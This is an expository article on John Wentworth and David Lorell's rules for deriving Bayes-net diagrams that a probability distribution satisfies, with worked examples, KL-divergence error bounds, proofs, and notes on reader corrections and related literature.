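# "Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets" by John Wentworth and David Lorell

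## What does it mean for a distribution to satisfy a diagram?

John Wentworth and David Lorell published *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, a collection of proof rules in probability theory, on the AI Alignment Forum on 16 November 2023. A Bayes net is a diagram of how several uncertain quantities are related, with a node for each quantity and arrows between some of the nodes. If some diagrams fit a probability distribution, the rules can be used to derive others that must fit it too.

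Wentworth and Lorell wanted the rules for their own work on natural latents (roughly, variables in one agent's model of the world that are sure to have a counterpart in another agent's model). Proofs in that area involve long products of conditional probabilities, and the rules replace this algebra with a short series of diagrams. The rules also apply when a distribution satisfies the starting diagrams only approximately, and each rule gives a bound on the approximation error for the derived diagram.

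### From the wet pavement to a factorization

A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of values of a set of variables. The post uses a standard example with five variables: the season, whether it rains, whether the sprinkler runs, whether the pavement is wet, and whether it is slippery. Four seasons and four yes-or-no variables give 64 combinations, and their probabilities must add up to one, so specifying the distribution takes 63 numbers.

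The usual diagram for this example has arrows from season to rain and to sprinkler, from rain and sprinkler to wet, and from wet to slippery. The variables with arrows pointing into a given variable are its parents, so the parents of wet are rain and sprinkler. The diagram has to be acyclic, meaning that nobody who follows the arrows ever comes back to the starting point. It corresponds to a product with one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents:

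$$P[\text{Season}]\;P[\text{Rain}\mid\text{Season}]\;P[\text{Sprinkler}\mid\text{Season}]\;P[\text{Wet}\mid\text{Rain},\text{Sprinkler}]\;P[\text{Slippery}\mid\text{Wet}]$$

These five tables need only 17 numbers between them. The saving comes from conditional independence. Two variables A and B are independent given C if, for someone who already knows C, learning B changes nothing about the probabilities of A; in symbols, $P[A\mid B,C]=P[A\mid C]$. Season and slipperiness surely go together, but in this model someone who knows that the pavement is wet learns nothing more about slipperiness from the calendar. (A frosty winter, with ice on dry-looking pavement, would break the model at exactly this point.)

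The chain rule writes any joint distribution as a product in which each factor is conditional on *all* the earlier variables. The diagram's product leaves some of those variables out. In the order season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery, it leaves rain out of the sprinkler factor, season out of the wet factor, and everything except wet out of the slippery factor. Each omission corresponds to a missing arrow, and a distribution satisfies the diagram exactly when the product with these omissions still equals the joint distribution.

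### The distribution comes first

In ordinary use, a modeller draws the diagram, fills in the five tables, and thereby defines a joint distribution. johnswentworth and Lorell turn this around. They take the joint distribution as given and use a diagram to state a property that the distribution may or may not have. A distribution over $X_1,\dots,X_n$ *satisfies* a diagram if and only if

$$P[X_1,\dots,X_n]=\prod_i P[X_i\mid X_{pa(i)}]$$

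where $pa(i)$ picks out the parents of $X_i$ and every probability on the right comes from $P$ itself.

On this reading, one distribution often satisfies many diagrams. Every distribution satisfies a diagram with an arrow between every two variables, which the post calls a "universal diagram", because its factorization is the chain rule. In a less trivial example, the post describes a widget on an assembly line, where flaws from one step cause flaws at the next. If the state of the widget after each step depends only on its state after the previous step, the distribution satisfies the chain $X_1\to X_2\to X_3\to X_4$. It also satisfies $X_1\leftarrow X_2\leftarrow X_3\to X_4$, as though flaws at step 3 caused flaws at earlier steps. Someone simulating the line could sample the state at step 3 first, work back to steps 2 and 1, then sample step 4, and the simulated widgets would have the right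 statistics.

An arrow therefore doesn't imply causation. If the arrows were read causally, the two widget diagrams would imply different effects of an engineer repairing the widget at step 2. The repair would affect the later steps in the first diagram and step 1 in the second. But a joint distribution only describes the line when nobody intervenes, and the same distributions satisfy both diagrams.

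An arrow doesn't imply dependence either, which is easier to miss. Suppose all five pavement variables were independent. Then $P[X_i\mid X_{pa(i)}]$ equals $P[X_i]$ whatever the parents are, so every diagram gives the same product, and the distribution satisfies every diagram over those variables, however many arrows it has. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, a later paper that uses the same notation, warn that "the graph does not assert that the factorization is minimal". One reader of the original post noticed that one of its diagrams implied an independence that another did not, and concluded that no distribution could satisfy both. That doesn't follow, because a distribution can satisfy a diagram and also have independences that the diagram doesn't imply.

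### Why this is not causal discovery

Another commenter, David Reber, asked how the rules relate to PC (Peter–Clark) and FCI (Fast Causal Inference), two algorithms for learning causal structure, and whether the rules and the algorithms make different assumptions. Their assumptions do differ. PC takes independence relations estimated from data and looks for the diagrams that entail them. According to *How to Discover Composition with the PC Algorithm*, the original proof that PC works assumed *faithfulness*, meaning that the distribution has all and only the independencies that the true causal diagram entails. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh list the same assumption for FCI, which, unlike PC, allows for unobserved common causes.

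An algorithm of this kind needs faithfulness or some weaker substitute to justify deleting an arrow. Fit alone can never justify it, because the universal diagram fits any data. Under faithfulness, the algorithm can treat an observed independence as a sign of a missing arrow.

That inference can go wrong. Suppose we toss two fair coins and let a third variable indicate whether they match. Any two of the variables are independent, but together they determine the third. The natural diagram has an arrow from each coin to the third variable, and the distribution satisfies it. But the first coin and the third variable are independent despite the arrow between them, so faithfulness fails. PC would find every pair independent and return a diagram with no arrows, which the distribution does not satisfy.

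None of this affects the rules, which take diagrams that the distribution satisfies and derive more diagrams that it satisfies. They don't determine whether it also satisfies some sparser diagram. Someone could still use them to help with discovery. If two groups of scientists had each found a diagram for the same system, they might be able to use the rules to combine the two into one with fewer arrows than either, but they would have to find the original diagrams some other way.

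The difference also matters when dependence is weak. Even where faithfulness holds exactly, a distribution can come close to violating it, and *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (2025) lists this near-unfaithfulness among the standing difficulties for FCI-style methods. A dependence too weak to detect looks like a missing arrow. Wentworth and Lorell can omit the arrow for a weak dependence without harm as long as they track the resulting error, which is small and which they can bound.

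### How wrong a diagram is

The measure they use is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from a distribution $P$ to a distribution $Q$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P[x]\,\log_2\frac{P[x]}{Q[x]}$$

This is the average, under $P$, of the log-ratio between the two probabilities. With base-2 logarithms, it is the average number of extra bits per sample needed to compress data from $P$ with a code designed for $Q$ rather than for $P$. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. $D(P\|Q)$ and $D(Q\|P)$ generally differ, and the true distribution always goes first here.

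A distribution satisfies a diagram *to within error ε* if

$$D\Big(P[X]\,\Big\|\,\prod_i P[X_i\mid X_{pa(i)}]\Big)\le\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0 this is the exact definition again. The comparison fills in the diagram's tables with $P$'s own conditional probabilities. Cowell (2013), in *Conditions Under Which Conditional Independence and Scoring Methods Lead to Identical Selection*, states that among all distributions that factorize over a given diagram, the one with $P$'s own conditionals has the smallest divergence from $P$. So the error measures how far $P$ is from the nearest distribution that satisfies the diagram exactly.

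Two coins are enough for a worked case. Each coin is fair, but they agree 90% of the time, so heads–heads and tails–tails each have probability 0.45 and the two mixed outcomes 0.05 each. Consider the diagram with two nodes and no arrow, which claims that the coins are independent. Its factorization gives every outcome probability 0.25, and the divergence is

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.45}{0.25}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.05}{0.25}=1-h(0.1)\approx 0.53\text{ bits}$$

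where $h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. In terms of storage, a record of a thousand such pairs takes about 2,000 bits if the archivist treats the coins as independent, and about 1,469 if the archivist exploits the agreement.

The error of the no-arrow diagram over two variables is always their *mutual information*, $I(A;B)$, which is the divergence from their joint distribution to the product of their separate distributions. It measures how much you learn about either variable by observing the other. For two fair coins it is at most 1 bit, which it reaches when they always agree, so 0.53 bits is a bad fit. If the coins agreed 60% of the time, the error would be only about 0.03 bits. A diagram with an arrow between the two variables, in either direction, has zero error.

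### One term for each variable

With more than two variables, the error of a diagram is a sum of non-negative terms, one for each variable. Most of the rules' proofs use this decomposition.

Number the variables so that no arrow points from a later variable to an earlier one. An acyclic diagram always allows at least one such ordering. Write $X_{<i}$ for all the variables before $X_i$. The chain rule gives $P[X]=\prod_i P[X_i\mid X_{<i}]$, and the diagram's factorization is $\prod_i P[X_i\mid X_{pa(i)}]$. Both products have one factor per variable in the same order, so the ratio inside the logarithm is a product of ratios, and the logarithm turns it into a sum:

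$$D\Big(P[X]\,\Big\|\,\prod_i P[X_i\mid X_{pa(i)}]\Big)=\sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{P[X_i\mid X_{<i}]}{P[X_i\mid X_{pa(i)}]}\right]$$

Now take a single term and do the averaging in two stages. Hold the earlier variables fixed and average over $X_i$ alone. The result is itself a KL divergence, between two distributions for $X_i$: the one that uses everything earlier, and the one that uses only the parents. Then average over the earlier variables. This gives

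$$D\Big(P[X]\,\Big\|\,\prod_i P[X_i\mid X_{pa(i)}]\Big)=\sum_i \mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(P[X_i\mid X_{<i}]\,\big\|\,P[X_i\mid X_{pa(i)}]\big)\Big]$$

Each term is an average of KL divergences, so none can be negative. (The outer average is easy to lose. Wentworth and Lorell left it out at first, and a reader pointed out that without it the right-hand side still depends on the values of the earlier variables and is not a number at all.)

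Cowell derived this split before the post was written, while showing that two supposedly rival methods of choosing a Bayes net are the same. In *Multivariate Information Bottleneck*, Friedman, Mosenzon and colleagues (2013) write each term as a conditional mutual information: the information that $X_i$ shares with its earlier non-parents once its parents are known. A term is zero exactly when $X_i$ is independent of those non-parents given its parents, so a diagram holds exactly when all these independencies do. Otherwise, the nonzero terms show where the diagram fails and by how much.

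In the pavement example, suppose that in every season it rains on half the days and the sprinkler runs on half the days, but a gardener runs it according to the weather, so that exactly one of the two happens on 90% of days. Suppose also that the rest of the model is right. Season has no earlier variables, and rain's only earlier variable is its parent, season, so neither can contribute any error. The sprinkler's term is 0.53 bits, as in the two-coin calculation, because the diagram's prediction for the sprinkler leaves out rain. The terms for wet and slippery are zero, so adding an arrow from rain to sprinkler would bring the total to zero. Frost on dry pavement would instead add error to the term for slippery.

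The ordering changes the individual terms but not their sum. The pavement diagram also allows putting the sprinkler before rain, and in that order the same 0.53 bits appear in rain's term instead of the sprinkler's.

It also matters that each term covers all the earlier variables jointly. Suppose the diagram with no arrows is tested on the two independent coins and the record of whether they match. The coins add nothing to the error, but the match record adds a full bit, because the two coins together determine it even though neither coin alone gives any information about it. Checking the variables in pairs would give an error of zero.

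## Which rules combine diagrams, and why do they hold?

Four of the post's five main rules have similar proofs. Each proof splits an error into parts that can't be negative, as in the split by variable above, and gets its bound by adding or dropping some of the parts. The remaining rule, re-rooting, needs only Bayes' rule and adds no error.

### Re-rooting a chain

The widget on the assembly line satisfied both $X_1\to X_2\to X_3\to X_4$ and $X_1\leftarrow X_2\leftarrow X_3\to X_4$. This is because a distribution that satisfies a chain whose arrows run outwards from one node also satisfies the same chain with the arrows running outwards from any other node.

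To prove it, we only have to move the starting node (the root) by one step. The factorization of the forward chain begins with $P[X_1]\,P[X_2\mid X_1]$, and by Bayes' rule

$$P[X_1]\,P[X_2\mid X_1]=P[X_1,X_2]=P[X_2]\,P[X_1\mid X_2]$$

Replacing the left-hand side with the right-hand side in the product gives the factorization of $X_1\leftarrow X_2\to X_3\to X_4$. Applying the same step to $P[X_2]\,P[X_3\mid X_2]$ then moves the root from $X_2$ to $X_3$.

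Suppose step 1 leaves a flaw in 10% of widgets, and step 2 never repairs a flaw but adds one to 10% of the sound widgets. Then 19% of widgets have a flaw after step 2, and the probability that one of these already had a flaw after step 1 is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. The probability of a flaw at both points is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 using the forward chain and 0.19 × (0.1/0.19) = 0.1 using the backward chain.

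The argument also applies when the chain is only approximately right. The old and new products are equal for any distribution $P$, so their divergences from $P$ are equal too. A real assembly line, for example, is only roughly a chain. Wentworth and Lorell mention a day of intermittent power cuts, which would make flaws more likely at every step at once. If such days make the forward chain diverge from $P$ by 0.2 bits, every re-rooted chain also diverges by exactly 0.2 bits.

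The rule extends to trees, in which every node except the root has one parent. It doesn't extend to every arrow, because $P[A]\,P[B\mid A]$ only turns into a joint probability if $B$ has no other parents. In the pavement diagram, the arrow from rain to wet can't be flipped this way because wet also depends on the sprinkler.

### The Frankenstein rule

Re-rooting rewrites a single diagram. The Frankenstein rule builds a new diagram out of parts of several.

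Suppose a distribution satisfies several diagrams over the same variables, and the diagrams have a shared ordering, meaning the variables can be ordered so that no arrow in any diagram points backwards. Then we can make a new diagram by taking each variable's incoming arrows from any one of the old diagrams, and the distribution will satisfy the new diagram too.

For example, let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be the states of a widget after three steps, with the chain $A\to B\to C$. Suppose step 2 consists of melting the widget down and recasting it, so that $A$ and $B$ are independent. As a diagram over all three variables, this independence is $A\to C\leftarrow B$. It has no arrow between $A$ and $B$, and it puts no restriction on $C$, which has both earlier variables as parents. The ordering $A,B,C$ suits both diagrams. Now take $B$'s parents from the second diagram (there are none) and $C$'s from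 the chain (only $B$). The new diagram has an arrow from $B$ to $C$ and none at $A$, so

$$P[A,B,C]=P[A]\,P[B]\,P[C\mid B]=P[A]\,P[B,C]$$

and $A$ is independent of $B$ and $C$ together. Neither of the original diagrams implies this by itself.

For the proof, number the variables in the shared ordering and write

$$t_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(P[X_i\mid X_{<i}]\,\big\|\,P[X_i\mid X_{pa_j(i)}]\big)\Big]$$

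for the term that variable $i$ contributes to the error of diagram $j$. Since the ordering is shared, $X_{<i}$ is the same set of variables in every diagram. If $\sigma(i)$ is the diagram that supplies the parents of $X_i$, the error of the new diagram is therefore the sum of the terms $t_{i\sigma(i)}$. Adding all the unused terms can only make the sum larger:

$$\sum_i t_{i\sigma(i)}\;\le\;\sum_i\sum_j t_{ij}\;\le\;\sum_j\varepsilon_j$$

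So if the original diagrams hold to within $\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2,\dots$, the new one holds to within the sum of these errors, and is exact if the originals are.

This bound is loose because it includes terms that the new diagram doesn't use. If we have a bound $\varepsilon_{ij}$ on each separate term, we can add up just the $\varepsilon_{i\sigma(i)}$ instead. The difference can be large when there are many diagrams. For example, if ten diagrams have the same parents for some variable, and that variable's term makes up the whole error of each, the simple bound includes the same term ten times.

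In the recasting example the two bounds agree, because the chain's error is all in $C$'s term, the other diagram's is all in $B$'s, and the new diagram uses both terms. If the recast widget still carries 0.03 bits of information about the original, and step 3 depends on the original for another 0.02 bits once the recast state is known, the new diagram has an error of exactly 0.05 bits.

The shared ordering is essential. Every distribution over two variables satisfies $A\to B$, and every one satisfies $B\to A$. If we could mix them freely, we could take $A$'s parents from $A\to B$ and $B$'s parents from $B\to A$. Neither variable would have any parents, and we would have proved that any two variables are independent. For the two coins that agree 90% of the time, we would have combined two diagrams with zero error into one with an error of 0.53 bits. The proof breaks down because $B$'s term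 in $B\to A$ is zero only when $B$ comes first, with no earlier variables to leave out. With $A$ first, leaving $A$ out of $B$'s factor costs the full 0.53 bits. (The opposite mix keeps both arrows and produces a loop.)

When a reader asked whether Wentworth and Lorell had invented all this, Wentworth replied that he hadn't got it from anywhere else but wouldn't be surprised if someone had done it before. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl had more or less proved the exact Frankenstein rule in *Causal Networks* (1988). Their theorem takes an ordering of the variables and, for each variable, a set of earlier variables that makes it independent of the other earlier ones. Drawing arrows from each set to its variable always gives a diagram that holds. If several diagrams hold and share an ordering, each supplies one such set for every variable, so by the theorem a new diagram can use any of those sets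 for each variable and still hold. The theorem covers only exact independence, though, while the Frankenstein rule also accounts for the errors when diagrams hold approximately.

### Joint independence

Suppose we roll three dice, and each die is independent of the other two taken together. Then all three are jointly independent, so $P[X_1,X_2,X_3]=P[X_1]\,P[X_2]\,P[X_3]$. Pairwise independence would not be enough, since the two coins and the match record from earlier are independent in pairs but not jointly.

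In the approximate version, if each variable $X_i$ has at most $\varepsilon_i$ bits of mutual information with all the others together, the diagram with no arrows holds to within the sum of the $\varepsilon_i$.

The post leaves the proof as an exercise in using the Frankenstein rule, and one commenter worked it out. The proof uses one diagram for each $i$, in which $X_i$ has no arrows and every two of the other variables have an arrow from the lower-numbered to the higher-numbered one. Those arrows restrict nothing, since they only reproduce the chain rule for the other variables. The diagram therefore requires only that $X_i$ be independent of the rest, and its error is the mutual information between them. All these diagrams share the ordering $X_1,\dots,X_n$, so the Frankenstein rule allows the parents of each $X_i$ to be taken from the diagram where it has none. The result is the diagram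 with no arrows.

The two Frankenstein bounds differ when one fair coin is tossed and the result is written in three notebooks. Each notebook shares 1 bit with the other two, so the simple bound is 3 bits. The true error is 2 bits, because the only possible outcomes are all-heads and all-tails, each with probability 1/2, and the diagram with no arrows gives each a probability of 1/8. The terms for the separate variables are as follows.

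| Error term (bits) | Diagram with $X_1$ isolated | Diagram with $X_2$ isolated | Diagram with $X_3$ isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $X_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The new diagram uses only the diagonal entries, 0 + 1 + 1, so the per-variable bound gives the correct 2 bits. The simple bound has an extra bit because it counts the information shared by the first two notebooks twice, once in the first column and once in the second.

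In information theory, this error of the no-arrow diagram is called the total correlation. For three variables, *Multivariate information measures* (2011) writes it as $I(X_1;X_2)+I(X_1,X_2;X_3)$, which is the same sum as in the per-variable bound. The same paper also gives a formula for the excess in the simple bound. The sum of each variable's information with all the others exceeds the total correlation by a quantity called the dual total correlation. This excess is 1 bit for the notebooks and 2 bits for the two coins and the match record, where the simple bound is again 3 bits but the true error is only 1.

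The same argument works conditional on a variable $Y$, placed at the start of the ordering with an arrow to every $X_i$. If $\varepsilon_i$ bounds the information that $X_i$ shares with the others once $Y$ is known, then the $X_i$ are jointly independent given $Y$, to within the sum of the $\varepsilon_i$.

### Factorization transfer

The factorization transfer rule adds a second distribution, $Q$, which we can think of as a simplified model of $P$. If $Q$ satisfies a diagram exactly and $D(P\|Q)\le\varepsilon$, then $P$ satisfies the diagram to within $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon=0$, this is trivial because $P$ and $Q$ are the same distribution.

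The rule holds because, as Cowell stated, $P$'s own conditional probabilities give the closest fit that the diagram allows. Call the distribution built from them $\hat P$, so that $\hat P[X]=\prod_i P[X_i\mid X_{pa(i)}]$. The log-ratio of $P$ to $Q$ is the log-ratio of $P$ to $\hat P$ plus the log-ratio of $\hat P$ to $Q$. Since $\hat P$ and $Q$ are both products over the same parents, the latter splits into one piece for each variable. Averaging under $P$ gives

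$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=D(P\,\|\,\hat P)+\sum_i\mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(P[X_i\mid X_{pa(i)}]\,\big\|\,Q[X_i\mid X_{pa(i)}]\big)\Big]$$

Wildberger, Guo and colleagues (2023) prove this identity in *On the Interventional Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, as part of a method for measuring how far an estimated causal model is from the true one. The sum on the right can't be negative, so $D(P\|\hat P)\le D(P\|Q)\le\varepsilon$. By definition, $D(P\|\hat P)$ is the error of the diagram for $P$, which completes the proof.

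Suppose someone models two coin flips as fair and independent, but in fact heads–heads comes up 40% of the time and each of the other three outcomes 20%. The divergence from the truth to the model is about 0.078 bits, so by the transfer rule the flips are independent to within 0.078 bits. Their actual mutual information is about 0.020 bits. The other 0.058 bits come from the model treating each flip as fair when it lands heads 60% of the time. This mistake doesn't affect whether the flips are independent, because a diagram with no arrows allows any bias.

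The rule is most useful for proving other rules, including most of the bookkeeping rules, which derive a new diagram from a single old one. The proof in the post's appendix has some conditional probabilities with a double bar instead of a single one, as in $P[X_i\,||\,X_{<i}]$, which looks like a divergence. Wentworth and Lorell give the Frankenstein and transfer proofs with the correct bars in Appendix A of their 2025 paper.

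### Stitching across a Markov blanket

The Frankenstein rule requires diagrams over the same variables, a condition that the post leaves implicit and that confused at least one reader. In practice, two models often share only some of their variables. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of separate models for a control system and its environment. Both models include the sensors and actuators, and the stitching rule joins the models at these shared variables.

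A thermostat reads a sensor $S$, updates its memory $M$, and sets a heater switch $H$, so its engineer draws $S\to M\to H$. In someone else's model of the room, the starting temperature $T_0$ affects the sensor, the sensor affects the heater, and the heater and the starting temperature both affect the later temperature $T_1$. That model has the arrows $T_0\to S\to H\to T_1$ and $T_0\to T_1$, but leaves out $M$.

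In general, $X$ stands for the variables that only the first model has (here $M$), $Z$ for those that only the second has ($T_0$ and $T_1$), and $Y$ for the shared ones ($S$ and $H$). The rule requires $Y$ to be a *Markov blanket* (a term Pearl coined in 1988) between $X$ and $Z$, which means that $X$ and $Z$ are independent given $Y$. As a diagram, the condition is $X\leftarrow Y\to Z$. For the thermostat, anyone who knows the sensor reading and the heater setting learns nothing more about the memory from the room's temperature.

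The two models can't establish this condition, because neither contains both $X$ and $Z$. When a reader asked what the blanket was for, Wentworth answered that without it there could be odd three-way interactions, such as one variable being the xor of two others. This happens with the coins and the match record if $X$ and $Y$ are the coins and $Z$ is the record. $X$ and $Y$ are independent, and so are $Y$ and $Z$, so a diagram with no arrows is exact for each pair. Stitching these diagrams together would make all three variables independent, which is wrong by one bit. The blanket condition also fails by one bit, because $Z$ determines $X$ once $Y$ is known.

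johnswentworth and Lorell add two side conditions:

- A shared variable may have parents in $X$ in the first diagram or parents in $Z$ in the second, but not both.
- The two diagrams must have a shared ordering.

In the stitched diagram, each $X$-variable takes its parents from the first diagram and each $Z$-variable from the second. A shared variable with a parent in $X$ takes its parents from the first diagram, and one with a parent in $Z$ takes them from the second. If it has neither, we can choose either diagram. For the thermostat, the sensor's parent is the room temperature and the heater's parent is the memory, which gives $T_0\to S\to M\to H\to T_1$ together with $T_0\to T_1$. The path through the memory replaces the room model's direct arrow from sensor to heater.

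The three notebooks, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, show what goes wrong without the condition on parents. Their diagrams are $X\to Y$ and $Z\to Y$. Both are exact, and so is the blanket, because $Y$ determines $X$ and $Z$. But $Y$ has a parent in each diagram. If we took its parents from the first, $Z$ would have no arrows in the stitched diagram, making it independent of $X$ and $Y$, which is off by 1 bit. The thermostat example has two room temperatures because of the ordering condition. With only one, $T$, the room model would be $H\to T\to S$, and the stitched diagram would loop from sensor to memory to heater to room and back to the sensor.

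The proof starts from the blanket. If the blanket holds exactly, the joint distribution is $P[X,Y]\,P[Y,Z]/P[Y]$, which statisticians call the *Markov combination* of $P[X,Y]$ and $P[Y,Z]$. According to *Building Hyper Dirichlet Processes for Graphical Models* (2008), Dawid and Lauritzen showed in 1993 how to build such a joint distribution from any two distributions that agree on the variables they share. Here the joint distribution already exists, and the blanket's error, $\varepsilon_{\text{blanket}}$, bounds its divergence from the Markov combination.

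Now let $L$ be the first diagram's factorization of $P[X,Y]$ and $R$ the second diagram's factorization of $P[Y,Z]$, with errors of at most $\varepsilon_{XY}$ and $\varepsilon_{YZ}$. If we put $L$ and $R$ into the combination in place of the true pieces, the log-ratios add:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{P[X,Y,Z]}{L\,R\,/\,P[Y]}\right]\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{blanket}}+\varepsilon_{XY}+\varepsilon_{YZ}$$

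The product $L\,R$ has two factors for each shared variable, one from each diagram, and the stitched diagram uses only one of them. Let $K$ be the product of all the factors that the stitched diagram uses, and $U$ the product of the leftovers. Because of the condition on parents, the leftover factors involve only shared variables. Because of the shared ordering, they contain no loop, so $U$ is itself a probability distribution over $Y$. The left-hand side is therefore a sum of two divergences:

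$$D\big(P[X,Y,Z]\,\big\|\,K\big)+D\big(P[Y]\,\big\|\,U\big)\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{blanket}}+\varepsilon_{XY}+\varepsilon_{YZ}$$

The first of these is the error of the stitched diagram. Dropping the other, which can't be negative, proves the rule.

For the thermostat, the leftover factors are $P[S]$ from the engineer's diagram and $P[H\mid S]$ from the room diagram. Their product is exactly $P[S,H]$, so the dropped term is zero. If the engineer's diagram is off by 0.02 bits, the room diagram by 0.03 and the blanket by 0.01, the stitched diagram is off by exactly 0.06 bits.

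Stitching may follow from the Frankenstein rule. The reader who had trouble with that rule later sketched how to get the same result by extending each diagram to all the variables and then applying Frankenstein repeatedly. The sketch works for the post's main example, but the reader didn't check the case where variables from the two sides alternate in the shared ordering, as they do for the thermostat and its room.

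## When does one diagram imply another, and can a list of rules be complete?

The Frankenstein and stitching rules combine several diagrams. The post also has what it calls bookkeeping rules, which derive a new diagram from a single old one. johnswentworth and Lorell list four, and in each the new diagram's error is supposed to be no larger than the old one's:

- We can add an arrow, as long as it doesn't create a loop.
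- We can merge two nodes into one that keeps all their arrows, again as long as no loop appears.
- We can reorder the nodes of a complete subgraph (a group of nodes with an arrow between every two) in any way that avoids loops.
- We can read off any conditional independence that a test called d-separation finds in the diagram.

The reordering rule turned out to be false. The other three are correct.

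Adding an arrow gives a variable another parent, so the diagram leaves out less of what came earlier, and that variable's error term can't increase. Merging variables has a similar effect. If we merge rain and sprinkler in the pavement diagram, we get a chain from season to the pair (rain, sprinkler), then to wet and slippery. The merged diagram doesn't restrict how rain and sprinkler are related, so the 0.53 bits of error that the gardener caused disappear. We couldn't merge season with wet, because rain is a child of season and a parent of wet, so the merged diagram would contain a loop.

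### Reading independences off a diagram

To test whether a diagram makes X and Z independent given some known variables, we look at every path between them, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A node on a path is a *collider* if the path's arrows on both sides point into it. The known variables block a path if either of these holds:

- The path passes through a known variable that is not a collider on it.
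- The path passes through a collider, and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is known.

If the known variables block every path between X and Z, they *d-separate* X and Z, and the two are independent given those variables in every distribution that satisfies the diagram.

In the pavement diagram, two paths connect rain and sprinkler. Knowing the season blocks the path through season. The path through wet is already blocked because wet is a collider, so rain and sprinkler are independent given the season. If we also learn that the pavement is slippery, the path through wet is unblocked, because slippery is downstream of wet. This makes sense, because if the pavement is slippery and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler was probably on.

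The test is also complete. Whenever it fails to separate two variables, some distribution satisfies the diagram and makes them dependent. Li (2024), in *A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies*, notes that the test is fast, taking time proportional to the number of arrows.

### The reordering rule that failed

Let A and C be the two fair coins from earlier, and let B record whether they match. The distribution satisfies A → B ← C. A and B form a complete subgraph because an arrow connects them, so the reordering rule would let us reverse that arrow to get C → B → A.

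The new diagram requires A to be independent of C given B, but B and C together determine A, so the diagram is wrong by one bit.

Wentworth withdrew the rule in an edit after a reader, Oli, helped find the error. He noted that reordering is still correct if no arrows enter the subgraph from outside, which is enough for the post's main example. He said he hadn't worked out the most general version.

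For a single arrow, the standard condition is that the arrow be *covered*. An arrow X → Y is covered if Y's parents are X and exactly the parents of X. If S stands for the parents they share, then

$$P[X\mid S]\,P[Y\mid S,X]=P[X,Y\mid S]=P[Y\mid S]\,P[X\mid S,Y]$$

and reversing the arrow doesn't change the error at all. By the same argument, we can reorder a whole complete subgraph if all its nodes have the same parents outside it. Re-rooting a chain also uses only covered arrows, because the root has no parents and its child has no other parent. In the xor example, A → B isn't covered, because C is a parent of B but not of A. We could add an arrow from C to A first and then reverse A → B safely, but we would end up with an arrow between every two variables, which is true of any distribution.

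David Maxwell Chickering proved in 1995 that two diagrams are equivalent exactly when a series of covered reversals turns one into the other. In 2002 he proved Christopher Meek's conjecture that if one diagram implies another, reversing covered arrows and adding new arrows can always turn the first into the second. So those two rules are a complete list for deriving one diagram from another over the same variables.

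### One theorem for every single-diagram rule

In October 2024 Wentworth replaced the separate bookkeeping rules with one theorem. Suppose every distribution that satisfies a diagram $G_1$ also satisfies a diagram $G_2$. Then for any distribution $P$, the error of $G_2$ is at most the error of $G_1$.

The proof takes $P$'s own conditional probabilities and multiplies them together as $G_1$ prescribes:

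$$Q[X]=\prod_i P[X_i\mid X_{pa_1(i)}]$$

where $pa_1(i)$ picks out the parents of $X_i$ in $G_1$. This $Q$ is a distribution that satisfies $G_1$ exactly, so by assumption it satisfies $G_2$ exactly. Its divergence from $P$, $D(P\|Q)$, is by definition the error of $G_1$. By the factorization transfer rule, $P$ therefore satisfies $G_2$ to within that error.

To apply the theorem to d-separation, we write "X and Z are independent given Y" as a diagram over all the variables. We put the variables of Y first, then those of X, then those of Z, then everything else. We draw an arrow from each variable to every later one, then delete the arrows from X to Z. The only restriction left is this independence, and the diagram's error is exactly the conditional mutual information $I(X;Z\mid Y)$. So if the independence follows by d-separation from a diagram with error ε, this conditional mutual information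 is at most ε.

Kenig (2021) had already proved that last bound in *Approximate Implication with d-Separation*, showing that the conditional mutual information is at most the sum of the errors in the independences that define the network. That sum equals the diagram's KL divergence. Kenig also gave a family of cases in which the two sides of the bound are equal, so it can't be improved in general. Wentworth's theorem is stronger when the conclusion is a whole diagram, because it bounds the diagram's total error by ε. That error may have a nonzero term for every variable but the first, and applying Kenig's bound to each term separately would only show that the total is at most $(n-1)\varepsilon$ for $n$ variables.

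This result depends on the arrows. In an undirected network, which has plain lines, a missing line means that two variables are independent given all the others. Deriving other independences from these requires the *intersection* rule: if X is independent of Y given W, and of W given Y, then X is independent of Y and W together. The rule is valid when every combination of values has positive probability. But Kenig (2023) proved in *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models* that it has no approximate version in which the error in the conclusion is at most proportional to the errors in the premises.

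The three notebooks show why, if the second and third each have an independent 1% chance of recording the coin wrongly. Every combination of records is then possible. The first notebook shares only 0.06 bits of information with either of the others once the remaining one is known, so both premises nearly hold. But it shares 0.98 bits with the other two together. As the copying errors become rarer, the premises' errors approach zero and the conclusion's error approaches one bit.

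### Can anyone list all the rules?

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, asked in a review of the post whether all rules of this kind could be classified. In a later comment she asked, more precisely, how hard it is for a computer to determine whether a diagram follows from a set of others. If some set of basic moves generated every such inference, and the number of moves needed had a suitable bound, she expected the problem to be in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes.

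The problem is easy when there is only one premise, because d-separation settles it. With several premises, it includes the much older problem of deciding which conditional independences follow from which others, since we can write any conditional independence as a diagram, as just described. According to Kühne and Yashfe (2022), in *On entropic and almost multilinear representability of matroids*, Judea Pearl and Azaria Paz conjectured in the 1980s that a finite set of axioms would cover all such implications. Milan Studený refuted the conjecture, and Dan Geiger and Pearl then asked whether an algorithm could decide them.

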